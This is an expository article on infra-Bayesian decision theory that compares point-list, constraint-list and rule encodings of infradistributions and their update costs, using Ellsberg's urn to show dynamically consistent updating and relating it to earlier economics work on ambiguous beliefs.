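# Finite representations of infradistributions and what they cost to update

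## Infradistributions and three ways to write them down

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of belief and decision for agents that cannot hold an exact model of the world. A Bayesian agent holds a probability distribution over possible outcomes and ranks its plans by their average value. An infra-Bayesian agent holds an *infradistribution*, which generalises a set of probability distributions, and ranks each plan by its lowest average value under any distribution in the set. It still averages where it has grounds for assigning probabilities, and assumes the worst case where it has none, a situation economists call *Knightian uncertainty*.

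Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, and Vanessa Kosoy introduced infradistributions in August 2020 as part of Kosoy's Learning-Theoretic Agenda, a programme of mathematical research on AI alignment. Most guarantees for a Bayesian learner assume that one of its hypotheses describes the environment perfectly. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, they point out that this assumption fails whenever the environment is computationally more complex than the learner. This is always true for an agent in the real world, since the world contains the agent itself and may contain more complex agents. Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) starts from the same problem, that the agent does not, or cannot, include the true environment among the possibilities it considers when it begins to learn.

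The solution is to let a hypothesis describe only part of the environment. Suppose an agent watches a stream of bits in which every second bit is 0 and the rest follow a pattern too complex for it to compute. No distribution it can compute will predict the whole stream, but the agent can learn to rely on the set of all distributions that put a 0 in every second place, which contains the true one. The lowest expected value over such a set is a lower bound that holds whichever member is true.

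One distribution over n outcomes takes n numbers to store. A set of distributions may take a few numbers or infinitely many, depending on the set and its representation. After each observation, the agent also has to compute a new set from the old one.

### Credal sets

Fix a finite set X of n outcomes. In a problem that unfolds over time, an outcome is a whole history of actions and observations. A function f on X gives each outcome a value, and a probability distribution p values f at its average:

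p(f) = sum over x of p(x) f(x).

A *credal set* is a closed convex set of probability distributions. Closed means the set contains its own limits, and convex means it contains every mixture of its members. Neither condition affects worst-case values. The value of a mixture lies between the values of the distributions being mixed, so adding mixtures to a set never lowers the minimum.

An *extreme point* of a convex set is a member that is not a mixture of two other members. For every f, the minimum of p(f) over a credal set occurs at an extreme point, so the extreme points are enough for every decision. With two outcomes, a distribution is determined by a single probability, so a credal set is a closed interval with at most two extreme points. With three outcomes, the distributions form a triangle, and a credal set can be any closed convex region inside it, such as a polygon or a disc.

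Statisticians and philosophers studied credal sets, under the heading of imprecise probability, long before infra-Bayesianism. *Reasoning about Expectation* (2014) describes a one-to-one correspondence between closed convex sets of probability measures and their lower expectations, the functions that return the worst-case average. It credits Peter Walley's 1991 work with connecting both to what he called coherent lower previsions. According to the *infra-Bayesianism* entry in nLab, an online mathematical encyclopaedia, infradistributions generalise credal sets in the same way that credal sets generalise probability distributions.

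### A-measures, worst cases and minimal points

An infradistribution also attaches a number to each member of the set. An agent that wants its later choices to agree with its earlier plans must keep track of value on histories that did not happen. The number records this value, which a set of distributions alone has no way to represent.

An *a-measure* (short for affine measure) is a pair (m, b), where m gives each outcome a nonnegative weight and b is a nonnegative number. The total of the weights, λ, need not be 1. The pair assigns a function f the value m(f) + b, where m(f) is the weighted sum of the values of f. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built what they describe as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, they write m as λ times a probability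 distribution. The distribution represents ordinary chance, λ represents how much that chance counts, and b represents value tied to branches that observation has excluded.

Given a set H of a-measures, its *expectation functional* is

h(f) = min over (m, b) in H of [ m(f) + b ].

Many different sets produce the same h. To choose a standard one, Appel and Kosoy make the set as large as possible without changing any worst-case value. They close it, add all mixtures, and then take the *upper completion*: for every (m, b) in the set, they add (m, b + c) for every c above 0. Each added pair has a higher value than the original on every f, so it never determines a minimum. (Their first version of the theory adds more pairs, for a reason that depends on which functions f are allowed.) A *minimal point* is an a-measure in the set that upper completion could not have added. Lowering b as far as the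 set allows gives a minimal point. Only minimal points affect worst-case values, and only the extreme ones among them are needed.

*Normalisation* requires h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, so an infradistribution gives the constant functions 0 and 1 the same values as a probability distribution does. In terms of the set, the smallest b must be 0 and the smallest λ + b must be 1. An *infradistribution* is then a normalised, closed, convex, upper-complete set of a-measures with a bound on λ. An *inframeasure* is the same object without the full normalisation. When the agent's policy influences what happens, one inframeasure is not enough, so the theory uses a *belief function*, which maps each policy to an inframeasure over histories.

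A small example has two outcomes and two extreme minimal points. Write a function as a pair of values (f₁, f₂), and take

A = ((0.5, 0.5), 0) and B = ((0.6, 0.1), 0.3).

A is an ordinary fair coin. B has a total weight of only 0.7, and makes up the difference with a guaranteed 0.3. Their values on four simple functions are:

| f | value under A | value under B | h(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
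| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The top and bottom rows show that the infradistribution is normalised. To picture the set, plot m₁ and m₂ on a horizontal plane and b as height. A lies on the plane, B is 0.3 above it, and the infradistribution is the segment from A to B together with every point directly above that segment. The points on the segment are the minimal points, and its two ends are the extreme minimal points.

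### The duality theorem

The passage from H to h loses nothing. Appel and Kosoy proved that infradistributions correspond one to one with functionals h that satisfy a short list of conditions, and that going from one to the other and back returns exactly the object one started with. In one direction the map is the minimum already given. In the other direction, H consists of all pairs (m, b) with

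b ≥ sup over f of [ h(f) − m(f) ].

The condition is equivalent to m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every admissible f. A pair therefore belongs to the set exactly when adding it would not lower any worst-case value.

This recovers exactly H because a closed convex set is the intersection of the half-spaces that contain it. Since H is upper-complete, half-spaces of the form m(f) + b ≥ d are enough, and for each f the tightest d is h(f). This construction is called Legendre–Fenchel duality.

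We can check this on the example with the weights m = (0.55, 0.3), which lie halfway between those of A and B. At f = (1, 1) the functional is 1 and m(f) is 0.85, so b must be at least 0.15. No other f requires a larger b, so the minimal pair is ((0.55, 0.3), 0.15), which is the midpoint of A and B, as expected.

Each condition on the set has a partner on the functional:

| Property of H | Property of h |
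|---|---|
| H is convex | h is concave |
| Minimal points have no negative weights | h is monotone: raising f never lowers h(f) |
| Minimal points have total weight λ at most C | h is Lipschitz with constant C: changing f by at most ε everywhere changes h(f) by at most Cε |
| The smallest b is 0 and the smallest λ + b is 1 | h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 |

A minimum of linear-plus-constant functions is concave whether or not the set one minimises over is convex. Requiring H to be convex makes it the one set that the recovery formula returns. An ordinary probability distribution is the special case in which h is linear, and much of probability theory (mixtures, products, conditioning) has a counterpart here because infradistributions replace linear with concave.

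### Crisp and general

An infradistribution is *crisp* if every minimal point is a probability distribution with b = 0. It then amounts to a credal set, and more recent expositions simply use that name; the 2020 introduction by Diffractor and Vanessa now opens with a notice that its notation is obsolete. On the functional side, crispness is the rule

h(c + af) = c + a h(f) for every constant c and every a ≥ 0,

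so a crisp belief responds to a change of units in the obvious way.

With a general infradistribution, halving the stakes need not halve the value. In the example, h(0, 1) is 0.4, with B as the worst case. If the stakes are halved to (0, 0.5), A gives 0.25 and B gives 0.35, so A becomes the worst case and the value is 0.25, more than half of 0.4. This happens because the guaranteed 0.3 in B does not shrink with the stakes. Each point of a general infradistribution needs only one more number, b, than a crisp one, and its weights can have a varying total, but the set of points can have a more complicated shape. For two outcomes, a crisp belief is an interval with at most two endpoints, while a general one is a set in three dimensions whose lower surface can have any number of corners or be smoothly curved.

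### Which functions count

So far "every f" has left open which functions are allowed. In August 2020 Appel and Kosoy allowed only functions with values in [0, 1], which suits a utility function whose worst possible outcome has utility 0 and whose best has utility 1. In December 2020 they changed to all bounded functions, which on a finite X means all functions.

The choice of admissible functions determines the upper completion. We can add to an a-measure any pair whose value is never negative on an admissible function, because adding it can never lower the total. If f ranges over all functions, the only such pairs are those with no weights and b ≥ 0, because if any outcome has a non-zero weight, some sufficiently large f of the wrong sign makes the value negative. If f stays within [0, 1], a pair can have any weights as long as b is at least as large as the total size of the negative ones.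 Appel and Kosoy named these pairs *sa-measures* (the s stands for "signed"), and the August convention adds all of them.

Suppose we add a third point, C = ((0.4, 0.1), 0.5), to A and B. C is B plus the pair ((−0.2, 0), 0.2), whose value, 0.2 − 0.2f₁, is never negative while f₁ is at most 1. Under the August convention C is therefore already in the set, and listing it changes nothing. Under the December convention C is new, and it lowers h(2, 2) from 1.7 to 1.5, since the values of A, B and C at f = (2, 2) are 2, 1.7 and 1.5. The same three pairs thus give a belief with two extreme minimal points under the August convention and three under the December convention, so a count of points is informative only if the convention is known.

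The December convention has tidier sets. They contain only a-measures, their minimal points are easy to find, and operations such as intersecting two beliefs behave much better. Appel spent a month trying to get similar behaviour from functions in [0, 1] before he gave up. But if the agent's utility does lie in [0, 1], the larger theory stores distinctions that never affect a decision, as with C. The normalisation also becomes a little arbitrary, because sending 1 to 1 is less natural when 1 is one constant among many than when it is the best possible outcome. The sets and counts that follow use the December convention.

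### Three encodings

A *point list* consists of the extreme minimal points. For the belief with A and B, the list has six numbers. Aryal and colleagues store their agent's beliefs this way and compare the method to describing a polytope (a many-dimensional polygon) by its vertices. To evaluate a plan, the agent computes m(f) + b for each point on the list and keeps the lowest result.

A *constraint list* writes out linear inequalities whose common solutions are the set. The belief with A and B is the set of all (m₁, m₂, b) such that

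4m₁ + m₂ = 2.5, 0.5 ≤ m₁ ≤ 0.6, and b ≥ 3m₁ − 1.5.

By the duality theorem, every function f contributes an inequality of this kind, m(f) + b ≥ h(f). The last inequality above comes from f = (−3, 0), for which h(f) = −1.5. The other conditions do not involve b, and no single function yields them, since a large enough b satisfies m(f) + b ≥ h(f) whatever the weights are. They come from the limits of infinitely many inequalities. For every t above 0, the function (t, 0) has h(t, 0) = 0.5t, so dividing its inequality by t gives m₁ + b/t ≥ 0.5. As t grows, b/t shrinks towards 0, leaving m₁ ≥ 0.5. A constraint list states these limits directly, alongside the inequalities from single functions. Evaluating a plan then means minimising m(f) + b subject to the constraints, which is a linear program, a standard problem with good solvers. Knowledge often comes as constraints. For example, *Interval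 POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026), a study of agents with unreliable sensors, starts from intervals on perception probabilities and treats them as defining a credal set. It then queries its approximation of the resulting beliefs by finding the extremes of linear functions.

The last encoding stores the functional as a *rule*, any procedure that takes f and returns h(f), without describing the set. For total ignorance over n outcomes, the rule is "return the smallest value of f". The point list for the same example has n entries, one for each distribution that puts all its weight on a single outcome, and the constraint list requires n non-negative weights that add up to 1. By the duality theorem, the rule determines the set completely, although computing the points from it may take a lot of work.

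A point list is finite only when the set is *polyhedral*, that is, when finitely many linear inequalities define it. The same condition governs the constraint list, and on the functional side it means that h is the minimum of finitely many linear-plus-constant functions. *Irrelevance and Independence Relations in Quasi-Bayesian Networks* (2013) restricts itself to such cases from the outset, taking only credal sets that a finite number of distributions generate. The restriction has content. Among the distributions over three outcomes, take all those within distance 0.1 of the uniform one. They form a disc, every point of its rim is extreme, and neither kind of list ever ends. A short rule handles it nonetheless:

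h(f) = f̄ − 0.1 √( sum over x of (f(x) − f̄)² ),

where f̄ is the plain average of the three values. An agent that insists on lists can only approximate the disc by a polygon, and must decide how many corners it can afford. Finiteness is also no promise of economy, since a polyhedral set may have few constraints and a great many vertices, or the reverse.

### The update

An observation narrows down the outcomes. Let L(x) be the probability that outcome x would produce what the agent has observed; for a plain event, L is 1 on the outcomes that remain possible and 0 on the rest. Let g be the *off-history value function*, which gives the value of the outcomes that the observation has ruled out. The *raw update* sends each a-measure in the set to

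(m, b) → ( mL, b + m((1 − L)g) ).

The new measure mL multiplies each weight by L(x), so weight on excluded outcomes disappears. Its value under g moves into b. The agent has to specify g because, once there are several a-measures to choose from, what each would have yielded elsewhere affects which of them is worst here. In terms of the functional, the raw update replaces h(f) by

h( Lf + (1 − L)g ),

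the old worst-case value of a function that agrees with f where the observation holds and with g where it does not.

The result is in general no longer normalised. The *normalised update* repairs this in two steps. It subtracts h((1 − L)g), the value that the agent would get if f were 0, and divides by

P = h( L + (1 − L)g ) − h( (1 − L)g ).

Renormalizing the set lowers every b by the same amount and then divides every m and b by P. Because these changes are the same for every member, they preserve the ranking of plans from the raw update. If the belief is a single distribution p, the terms in g cancel, leaving p(Lf)/p(L), which is Bayes' rule.

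For a set, P is only loosely a probability. It is the difference in the agent's worst-case value between a plan worth 1 throughout the observed event and a plan worth 0 there, with g giving the value elsewhere in both cases. When P is 0, nothing the agent could still obtain would improve the worst case, and the normalised update does not exist. This corresponds to the Bayesian problem of conditioning on an event of probability 0.

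Updating twice with the same g is equivalent to updating once on both observations, so the order of the evidence does not matter. The raw update is also linear in (m, b) for fixed g, so it produces no new extreme points, as Aryal and colleagues observe.

### Counting the cost

Three quantities let us compare encodings. *Numbers stored* is how many real numbers the agent keeps between observations. *Work per query* is the arithmetic needed to find h(f) for one new f, so an agent that compares a thousand plans does this work a thousand times. *Work per update* is the arithmetic needed to turn an encoding of the old belief into an encoding of the new one, once L and g are known.

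A list of K points over n outcomes takes K(n + 1) numbers to store. A query takes about Kn multiplications, as many additions, and K − 1 comparisons. The raw update goes through the list once, in time proportional to Kn. If the observation is a plain event that leaves k outcomes possible, each point then needs only k weights and its b, so storage falls to K(k + 1). Normalising takes two more passes, to find the smallest b and the smallest λ + b on the updated list. Some of the K points may now be redundant. The agent can keep them without affecting the answers, or test each point with a linear program that checks whether some mixture of the others is at least as low.

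Each constraint has a coefficient for each of the n weights, a coefficient for b, and a bound, so an agent with J constraints stores J(n + 2) numbers. A query is a linear program in n + 1 unknowns. The update is less straightforward than for points, because the formula maps individual a-measures, and the agent needs inequalities that describe the set of all the results. To get them, it may have to eliminate the weights on excluded outcomes from the old inequalities.

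A rule takes as much memory as its parameters, and a query takes as much computation as running the rule's procedure. The agent can defer nearly all the work of an update. It stores L and (1 − L)g, at most 2n numbers, leaves the old rule unchanged, and from then on evaluates it at Lf + (1 − L)g instead of f. This substitution adds n multiplications and n additions to each later query. Normalising requires two evaluations of the old rule, whose results the agent can store.

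## Ellsberg's urn: updating a set of two probability distributions

Two distributions over three outcomes are enough to show why an update needs an off-history value. The example is an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an undisclosed proportion. Someone draws one ball at random.

In the order (red, black, yellow), the distributions that fit this description run from (1/3, 0, 2/3), if there are no black balls, to (1/3, 2/3, 0), if there are no yellow ones. Call the first the *yellow end* of the set and the second the *black end*. The credal set consists of the two ends and all their mixtures. (Ninety balls allow only 61 of these distributions, but the rest do not change any worst case.) As a point list the belief takes eight numbers, three weights and b = 0 for each end. As a rule it is

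h(f) = 1/3 f(red) + 2/3 min( f(black), f(yellow) ),

because the worst case puts all sixty unknown balls on whichever of black and yellow pays less.

A bet that pays 1 on red is worth 1/3 by this rule, and a bet that pays 1 on black is worth 0. If both bets also pay 1 on yellow, red-or-yellow is still worth only 1/3, since there may be no yellow balls, while black-or-yellow is worth 2/3 whatever the urn contains. So the agent prefers red to black, and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. People typically choose the same way, and no single distribution explains both choices. Preferring red to black requires red to be more probable than black. Under any one distribution, the payment on yellow adds the same amount to the expected value of both bets, so preferring black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow requires black to be more probable than red.

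### A plan for "not yellow"

To turn this into a problem about updating, let the agent bet after it has learned something. If the ball is yellow, the game ends and the agent receives a prize y, whose size it knows from the start. If the ball is not yellow, the agent hears exactly that and then bets on red or on black, for a payoff of 1 if it is right. Before the draw, its two plans have these worst-case values:

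| Prize for yellow | Plan to bet on red | Plan to bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

For y between 0 and 1, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 2y/3, so red is better when y is below 1/2 and black is better when y is above it. The worst case for a bet on black is an urn with no black balls. Two thirds of the balls in that urn are yellow, so a larger prize for yellow makes the worst case less bad.

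An agent can do even better by dividing its stake, with s on red and 1 − s on black. The worst-case value is highest at s = 1 − y, where black and yellow both pay y, so the unknown proportion makes no difference and the plan is worth (1 + y)/3. With y = 1/2 this is 1/2, compared with 1/3 for putting the whole stake on red or black.

### Conditioning each distribution separately

The obvious way to update a set of distributions is to apply Bayes' rule to each one, which economists call full Bayesian updating. Conditioning on "not yellow" turns the yellow end into (1, 0), which is certainty of red, and the black end into (1/3, 2/3). The distributions in between give red every probability from 1/3 to 1. A bet on red is now worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0, so the agent bets on red.

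The prize for yellow no longer affects the calculation. With y = 0 the agent does what it planned. With y = 1 it planned to bet on black, but it now abandons that plan, even though it has learned only that the situation it planned for has arrived. This failure is called *dynamic inconsistency*. Letting the agent divide its stake does not fix the problem, because the conditioned set then recommends half on each colour for every y, which was the best plan only for y = 1/2.

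Another party could profit from the agent's change of mind. Take y = 1 and whole-stake bets. Before the draw, an agent that expects to end up betting on red values the game at 1/3, but it values the plan to bet on black at 2/3, so it would pay 0.3 to have its bet fixed on black. Once it hears "not yellow", it values a bet on black at 0 and a bet on red at 1/3, so it would pay another 0.3 to be released. It has then paid 0.6 for a bet on red that it could have had for nothing. An agent that foresaw the second offer might refuse the first. A series of trades that are each acceptable when offered, but that together are certain to lose money, is called a Dutch book.

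Updating each distribution by Bayes' rule causes two problems. First, it divides each distribution by the probability it gave to the observation, which is 1/3 for the yellow end and 1 for the black end, and this can change which end gives the smaller value. Second, it discards the expected payoff from yellow balls. Under the plan to bet on black with y = 1, the expected payoff is 2/3 at both ends, but at the yellow end all of it comes from yellow balls, so conditioning reduces it to 0.

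### Updating with a value for yellow

The infra-Bayesian update keeps the value earned on yellow and divides every point by the same number. Let g be the off-history value of yellow. Writing an a-measure over red and black as (weight on red, weight on black; b), the raw update sends

yellow end → (1/3, 0; 2g/3)

black end → (1/3, 2/3; 0).

The corresponding rule is 1/3 f(red) + 2/3 min( f(black), g ), which is the old rule with g written in for f(yellow). If g is the prize that yellow would really have paid, the updated value of a bet is exactly the value that the complete plan had before the draw. The agent therefore ranks its bets after the observation as it ranked them before. Nothing more is needed to prove dynamic consistency, provided that all the plans pay the same on yellow. (If the agent's choice now could affect what it would have received on yellow, g has to vary with its policy.)

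For g between 0 and 1 the smallest b is 0 and the smallest λ + b is (1 + 2g)/3. Dividing by the latter gives the normalised update:

| g | Yellow end | Black end | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0; 0) | (1, 2; 0) | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | (1/2, 0; 1/2) | (1/2, 1; 0) | 2/3 |
| 1 | (1/3, 0; 2/3) | (1/3, 2/3; 0) | 1 |

With g = 1, a bet on red is worth 1 under the yellow end and 1/3 under the black end, so its worst case is 1/3. A bet on black is worth 2/3 under both, so the agent bets on black, as it planned. The belief is no longer crisp, because only 1/3 of the yellow end's weight is left and the rest has moved into b.

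With g = 0, red is worth 1 and black is worth 0, so the agent bets on red. Both points have b = 0, but the weights of the black end add up to 3, so it is not a probability distribution either.

The middle row shows the expected values at the point of indifference, with red and black each worth 1/2 and an even division of the stake worth 3/4. Multiplying these by the divisor, 2/3, gives the values from before the draw, which were 1/3 for each colour and 1/2 for the even division.

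If all payoffs lie in [0, 1], some of these points are redundant. With g = 0, the value of a bet under the black end exceeds its value under the yellow end by 2f(black). This is never negative, so the black end never gives the lower value and can be dropped. Only (1, 0; 0) is left, and the agent acts as if it were certain of red. With g = 1, the yellow end exceeds the black end by 2/3 (1 − f(black)), which is also never negative. Only (1/3, 2/3; 0) is left, and the agent acts as if black were twice as probable as red. With g = 1/2, the difference between the ends is 1/2 − f(black), which can have either sign, so the agent needs both. In the [0, 1] theory, then, the list has one point when g is 0 or 1 and two points for every g in between. If payoffs may be any real numbers, as in the later theory, the list has two points for every g from 0 to 1, because a payoff of −1 on black makes the black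 end lower when g = 0, and a payoff of 2 on black makes the yellow end lower when g = 1.

The cost of the update is small in every encoding, though the work takes different forms. The point list goes from eight numbers to six, or to three where one point is redundant. The constraint list before the observation consists of

m(red) = 1/3, m(black) + m(yellow) = 2/3, m(black) ≥ 0, m(yellow) ≥ 0, b ≥ 0.

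Here the agent has to eliminate m(yellow), which it can do by substituting 2/3 − m(black). The raw update then leaves

m(red) = 1/3, 0 ≤ m(black) ≤ 2/3, b ≥ g(2/3 − m(black)),

so five constraints with 25 coefficients become four with 16. An equation made the elimination easy in this case; inequalities alone would have required more work. An agent that stores the rule only has to remember g.

### Types of infradistribution

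The three rows of the table show different kinds of infradistribution. Appel and Kosoy classify infradistributions by conditions on their minimal points, and each condition corresponds to a rule for h. As before, λ is the total weight of a point.

| Type | Condition on the minimal points | Rule for h |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | b = 0 | h(af) = a h(f) for a ≥ 0 |
| Cohomogeneous | λ + b = 1 | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a h(1 + f) for a ≥ 0 |
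| C-additive | λ = 1 | h(c + f) = c + h(f) for every constant c |
| Crisp | λ = 1 and b = 0 | h(c + af) = c + a h(f) for a ≥ 0 |
| Sharp | they are all the probability distributions on some set C of outcomes | h(f) is the lowest value of f on C |

A homogeneous belief is a set of measures whose totals may differ. Its functional is linear along any line that starts from the constant function 0. The functional of a cohomogeneous belief is linear along any line that starts from the constant function 1, and a cohomogeneous point can be read as an experiment that takes place with probability λ and otherwise gives a reward of 1. C-additivity lets the agent take a constant, such as the reward it has already collected, outside the expectation. Any two of these three properties imply the third and make the belief crisp, which follows directly from the conditions on λ and b. Sharp beliefs are crisp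 beliefs that contain no probabilities, only a list of outcomes from which the worst may happen.

Before the update, the urn's infradistribution is crisp. It is not sharp, because every distribution in the set gives red a probability of exactly 1/3. After updating on "not yellow", the infradistribution is homogeneous for g = 0, cohomogeneous for g = 1, and none of the five types for g = 1/2.

The same thing happens in general. Of these properties, updating reliably preserves only homogeneity when g = 0 and cohomogeneity when g = 1. With g = 0 the raw update adds nothing to b, so points with b = 0 keep it. With g = 1, whatever weight a point loses reappears in its b, and λ + b stays the same. Subtracting the smallest b from every point and dividing by P then brings the sum back to 1. No choice of g protects C-additivity or crispness in this way, because points that gave the observation different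 probabilities are left with different amounts of weight, and a common divisor cannot bring them all back to 1. (If every distribution gives the observation the same probability, as both ends do for "not red", and g is constant, the belief stays crisp.)

Sharpness can also fail, though sometimes only when payoffs can exceed 1. Suppose the agent knows nothing about the colour of the ball, so that its extreme points are certainty of red, certainty of black and certainty of yellow. Updating on "not yellow" with g = 1 gives (1, 0; 0), (0, 1; 0) and (0, 0; 1). The last point gives every bet the value 1. If payoffs never exceed 1, this point is redundant and the updated belief is total ignorance between red and black, as one would hope. If payoffs can exceed 1, it caps the value of every bet at 1, and the belief is no longer sharp.

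Kosoy has said it is unclear which of these types an agent needs. Crisp beliefs are the easiest to work with. Her theory of agents embedded in a physical world seems to fit cohomogeneous beliefs better, and her first results on learning suggest a class narrower than crisp. If an agent needs crisp beliefs at every step, the urn example shows that it cannot get them from this update without some restriction on what it observes.

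### Choosing g when yellow does not matter

So far g has been the prize that yellow would have paid. Sometimes there is no such prize, or the agent does not care about it, and the agent wants the nearest equivalent of ordinary conditioning. Setting g = 0 looks natural because it deletes the weight on excluded outcomes. Appel and Kosoy said in their first account of the update that it gives the closest analogies with probability theory. Appel later argued that g = 1 is the better choice.

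His argument concerns which distributions determine the worst case. Suppose one distribution gave the observation probability 0.2 and another gave it 0.9. Suppose also that some plan has a conditional expected value of 0.5 under both. With g = 0, the first distribution gives the plan 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and the second gives it 0.45. The first value is lower only because the first distribution has less weight left, and that distribution will usually give lower values for other plans too. Rescaling does not change which is lower. The agent's decisions therefore rest mainly on the distribution that predicted the observation worst, when evidence should shift influence toward the one that predicted it best.

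With g = 1, the probability that a distribution placed elsewhere is added as guaranteed value. The plan is now worth 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 under the first distribution and 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55 under the second, so the distribution that predicted the observation better sets the plan's value. In the urn, when payoffs were in [0, 1], g = 0 kept only the yellow end, which gave "not yellow" a probability of 1/3, while g = 1 kept the black end, which gave it a probability of 1. For a crisp belief, the divisor P is the lowest probability that any member gives to the observation when g = 0, and the highest when g = 1.

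The case against g = 0 is clearest when the agent is totally ignorant about the colour. One extreme point is then certainty of yellow, which gives "not yellow" probability 0. After the update with g = 0, the value of this point is 0 for every bet. The worst case is therefore 0 for every bet with non-negative payoffs, so P is 0 and the normalised update does not exist. The distribution that prevents the update is one that the agent's observation of "not yellow" has ruled out.

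The argument is convincing for an agent with no stake in yellow, but it does not show that g = 0 is always a mistake. If yellow would have paid 0, betting on red was the best plan before the draw, and g = 0 is the value that preserves that plan. Appel makes the same distinction. An agent that wants to stay consistent with its earlier plans has to use its actual utility on the histories that did not happen.

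The choice of g = 1 also depends on the scale of payoffs. In the urn, g enters only through min( f(black), g ), so its effect depends on whether it lies above or below the amounts that black might pay. If black can pay 10, then g = 1 is a low prize, and g would have to be at least 10 to have the effect that Appel wants. When payoffs have no upper limit, no constant is high enough for every bet.

### The same rule in economics

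Economists had this update long before infra-Bayesianism. *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) gives axioms for several update rules for agents without a unique prior. As Pires explains, one family of these rules fixes a single act h for the case where the event E does not occur. An act is what the previous section called a function f, and h here is a payoff, not an expectation functional. After learning E, the agent prefers one act to another exactly when it previously preferred the first to the second with both changed to equal h outside E. This is the raw update with h in place of g, stated as a rule about preferences.

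The two economists favoured setting h to the best available prize, which on [0, 1] means g = 1, and they called the result pessimistic. According to Pires, the pessimism is in the agent's attitude to the news, because an agent that believes it would have won the best prize if E had not occurred is bound to be disappointed that E occurred. The label is therefore consistent with Appel's description of the same choice, in which things go well if the observation does not happen.

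Gilboa and Schmeidler also connected this choice with maximum likelihood, a rule that keeps only the priors that gave the observation the highest probability and conditions them on it. They proved the connection for agents that can be described both by a set of priors and by non-additive probabilities, where the probabilities of separate events need not add up. The urn can be described both ways, and its non-additive probabilities are 0 for black, 0 for yellow and 2/3 for black-or-yellow. Maximum likelihood keeps the black end and conditions it to (1/3, 2/3), which is also the result of g = 1 for payoffs in [0, 1].

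Where the two rules disagree, g = 1 discards less than maximum likelihood does. In the earlier example, where the two distributions gave the observation probabilities 0.2 and 0.9, maximum likelihood drops the first distribution. With g = 1, a plan with conditional value 0 under the first and 0.9 under the second scores 0.8 under the first and 0.91 under the second. The plan's worst-case score is therefore 0.8, which comes from the distribution that maximum likelihood would have dropped.

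Fixing the off-history value at the best prize makes the agent bet on black whatever yellow would have paid. This breaks the plan to bet on red when y = 0, whereas separate conditioning breaks the plan to bet on black when y = 1. To keep both plans, the off-history value must change with the actual prize.

In 2020 Appel and Kosoy said they had arrived at sets of distributions and nonlinear expectations independently of the earlier literature. They claimed two main innovations for infra-Bayesianism: the extra number b, which makes a dynamically consistent update possible, and the connection with reinforcement learning. Kosoy has since narrowed the claim, writing that the correct update rule already appears in the 1993 paper, in an equivalent form without a-measures or functionals, and that the main novelty is the combination of imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, along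 with what follows from it.

The a-measure form still makes a practical difference to an agent that has to store its beliefs. Under a rule about preferences, the agent has to keep its original preferences because it consults them for every new question. With a-measures, it can store the result of the update instead. Once it has computed the two points for g = 1, it can forget the weight on yellow and the prize, since b contains everything later decisions need from them.

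*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) also achieves consistency, but without b, by applying Bayes' rule to a subset of the priors. The subset depends on the agent's preferences, the event, and the decision problem, including the act the agent chose at the start. In the urn with y = 1, conditioning only the black end gives (1/3, 2/3), and the agent keeps to its plan of betting on black. With y = 0, it can condition the whole set and keep to red. Hanany and Klibanoff describe their rules as the first to reconcile typical behaviour in Ellsberg's problem with dynamic consistency for every non-null event. The updated belief is always an ordinary set of distributions. The prize for yellow affects which distributions are in the set, whereas in the infra-Bayesian version it affects the number b attached to each.

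### Should a prize that nobody can win matter?

Both of these methods are open to the same objection. Suppose two agents learn that the ball drawn from an urn is not yellow. One had been promised 1 if it was yellow, and the other had been promised nothing. Neither can now receive anything for yellow, and the promise gave neither of them any information about the black balls. Yet under both methods, the first agent should bet on black and the second on red. If a belief is an opinion about the urn, two people with the same evidence should not form different beliefs because of a prize that can no longer be won. The principle behind this objection, that only what can still happen should count, is called *consequentialism* in this literature.

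The agent's preference already depended on the prize for yellow before it observed anything. It preferred to bet on red if yellow paid 0 and on black if yellow paid 1. These are Ellsberg's choices, and they come from taking the worst case over the set. If the agent keeps to its plan in each case, its bet after "not yellow" must also differ between the two cases. So no agent can make Ellsberg's choices, keep to its plans and ignore the prize for yellow all at once. An agent that conditions each distribution separately ignores the prize and gives up its plans. A Bayesian with a single distribution keeps to its plans and ignores the prize, because the terms in g cancel, but it cannot make Ellsberg's choices.

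So the complaint does not reveal a flaw in the update formula. Someone who finds the complaint compelling can instead conclude that an agent should have a single prior. Infra-Bayesians cannot easily accept that conclusion, because they adopted sets of distributions to handle the case where a computable prior does not include the true environment.

Kosoy argues from learning theory for keeping dynamic consistency, though one could give it up. Guarantees for a learning algorithm compare its performance with the best possible performance, as judged from its initial prior. An algorithm built to meet such a guarantee should keep choosing its actions from the standpoint of that prior. She allows that an agent may sometimes have reason to trust its present judgement over its past one, and that a different kind of updating is then appropriate.

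One reader of the original introduction doubted that the requirement matters much for limited agents that revise their models in fundamental ways. He pointed out that the strongest arguments for it are Dutch-book arguments, which depend on the agent returning to a situation much like the one it started in. Kosoy saw no reason to weaken a condition that the theory already meets, but she expected practical algorithms to use simpler updates. She suspected that in environments where the agent can get from any state to any other, an update that forgets everything except the current state would lose only a limited amount of expected utility. If she is right, many agents could approximate the off-history value without losing much expected utility. The urn is not such an environment, because a yellow ball ends the game for good.

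### What a non-crisp belief claims

A related doubt is about what the updated belief means. A crisp belief is true if the true distribution lies in the set and false otherwise. It is harder to see what would make the pair (1/3, 0; 2/3) and (1/3, 2/3; 0) true. In another exchange about the introduction, a reader suggested to Kosoy that some aspect of reality ought to determine which a-measures an agent has. Otherwise, he said, one seems to be choosing the set to rationalise behaviour one already had in mind.

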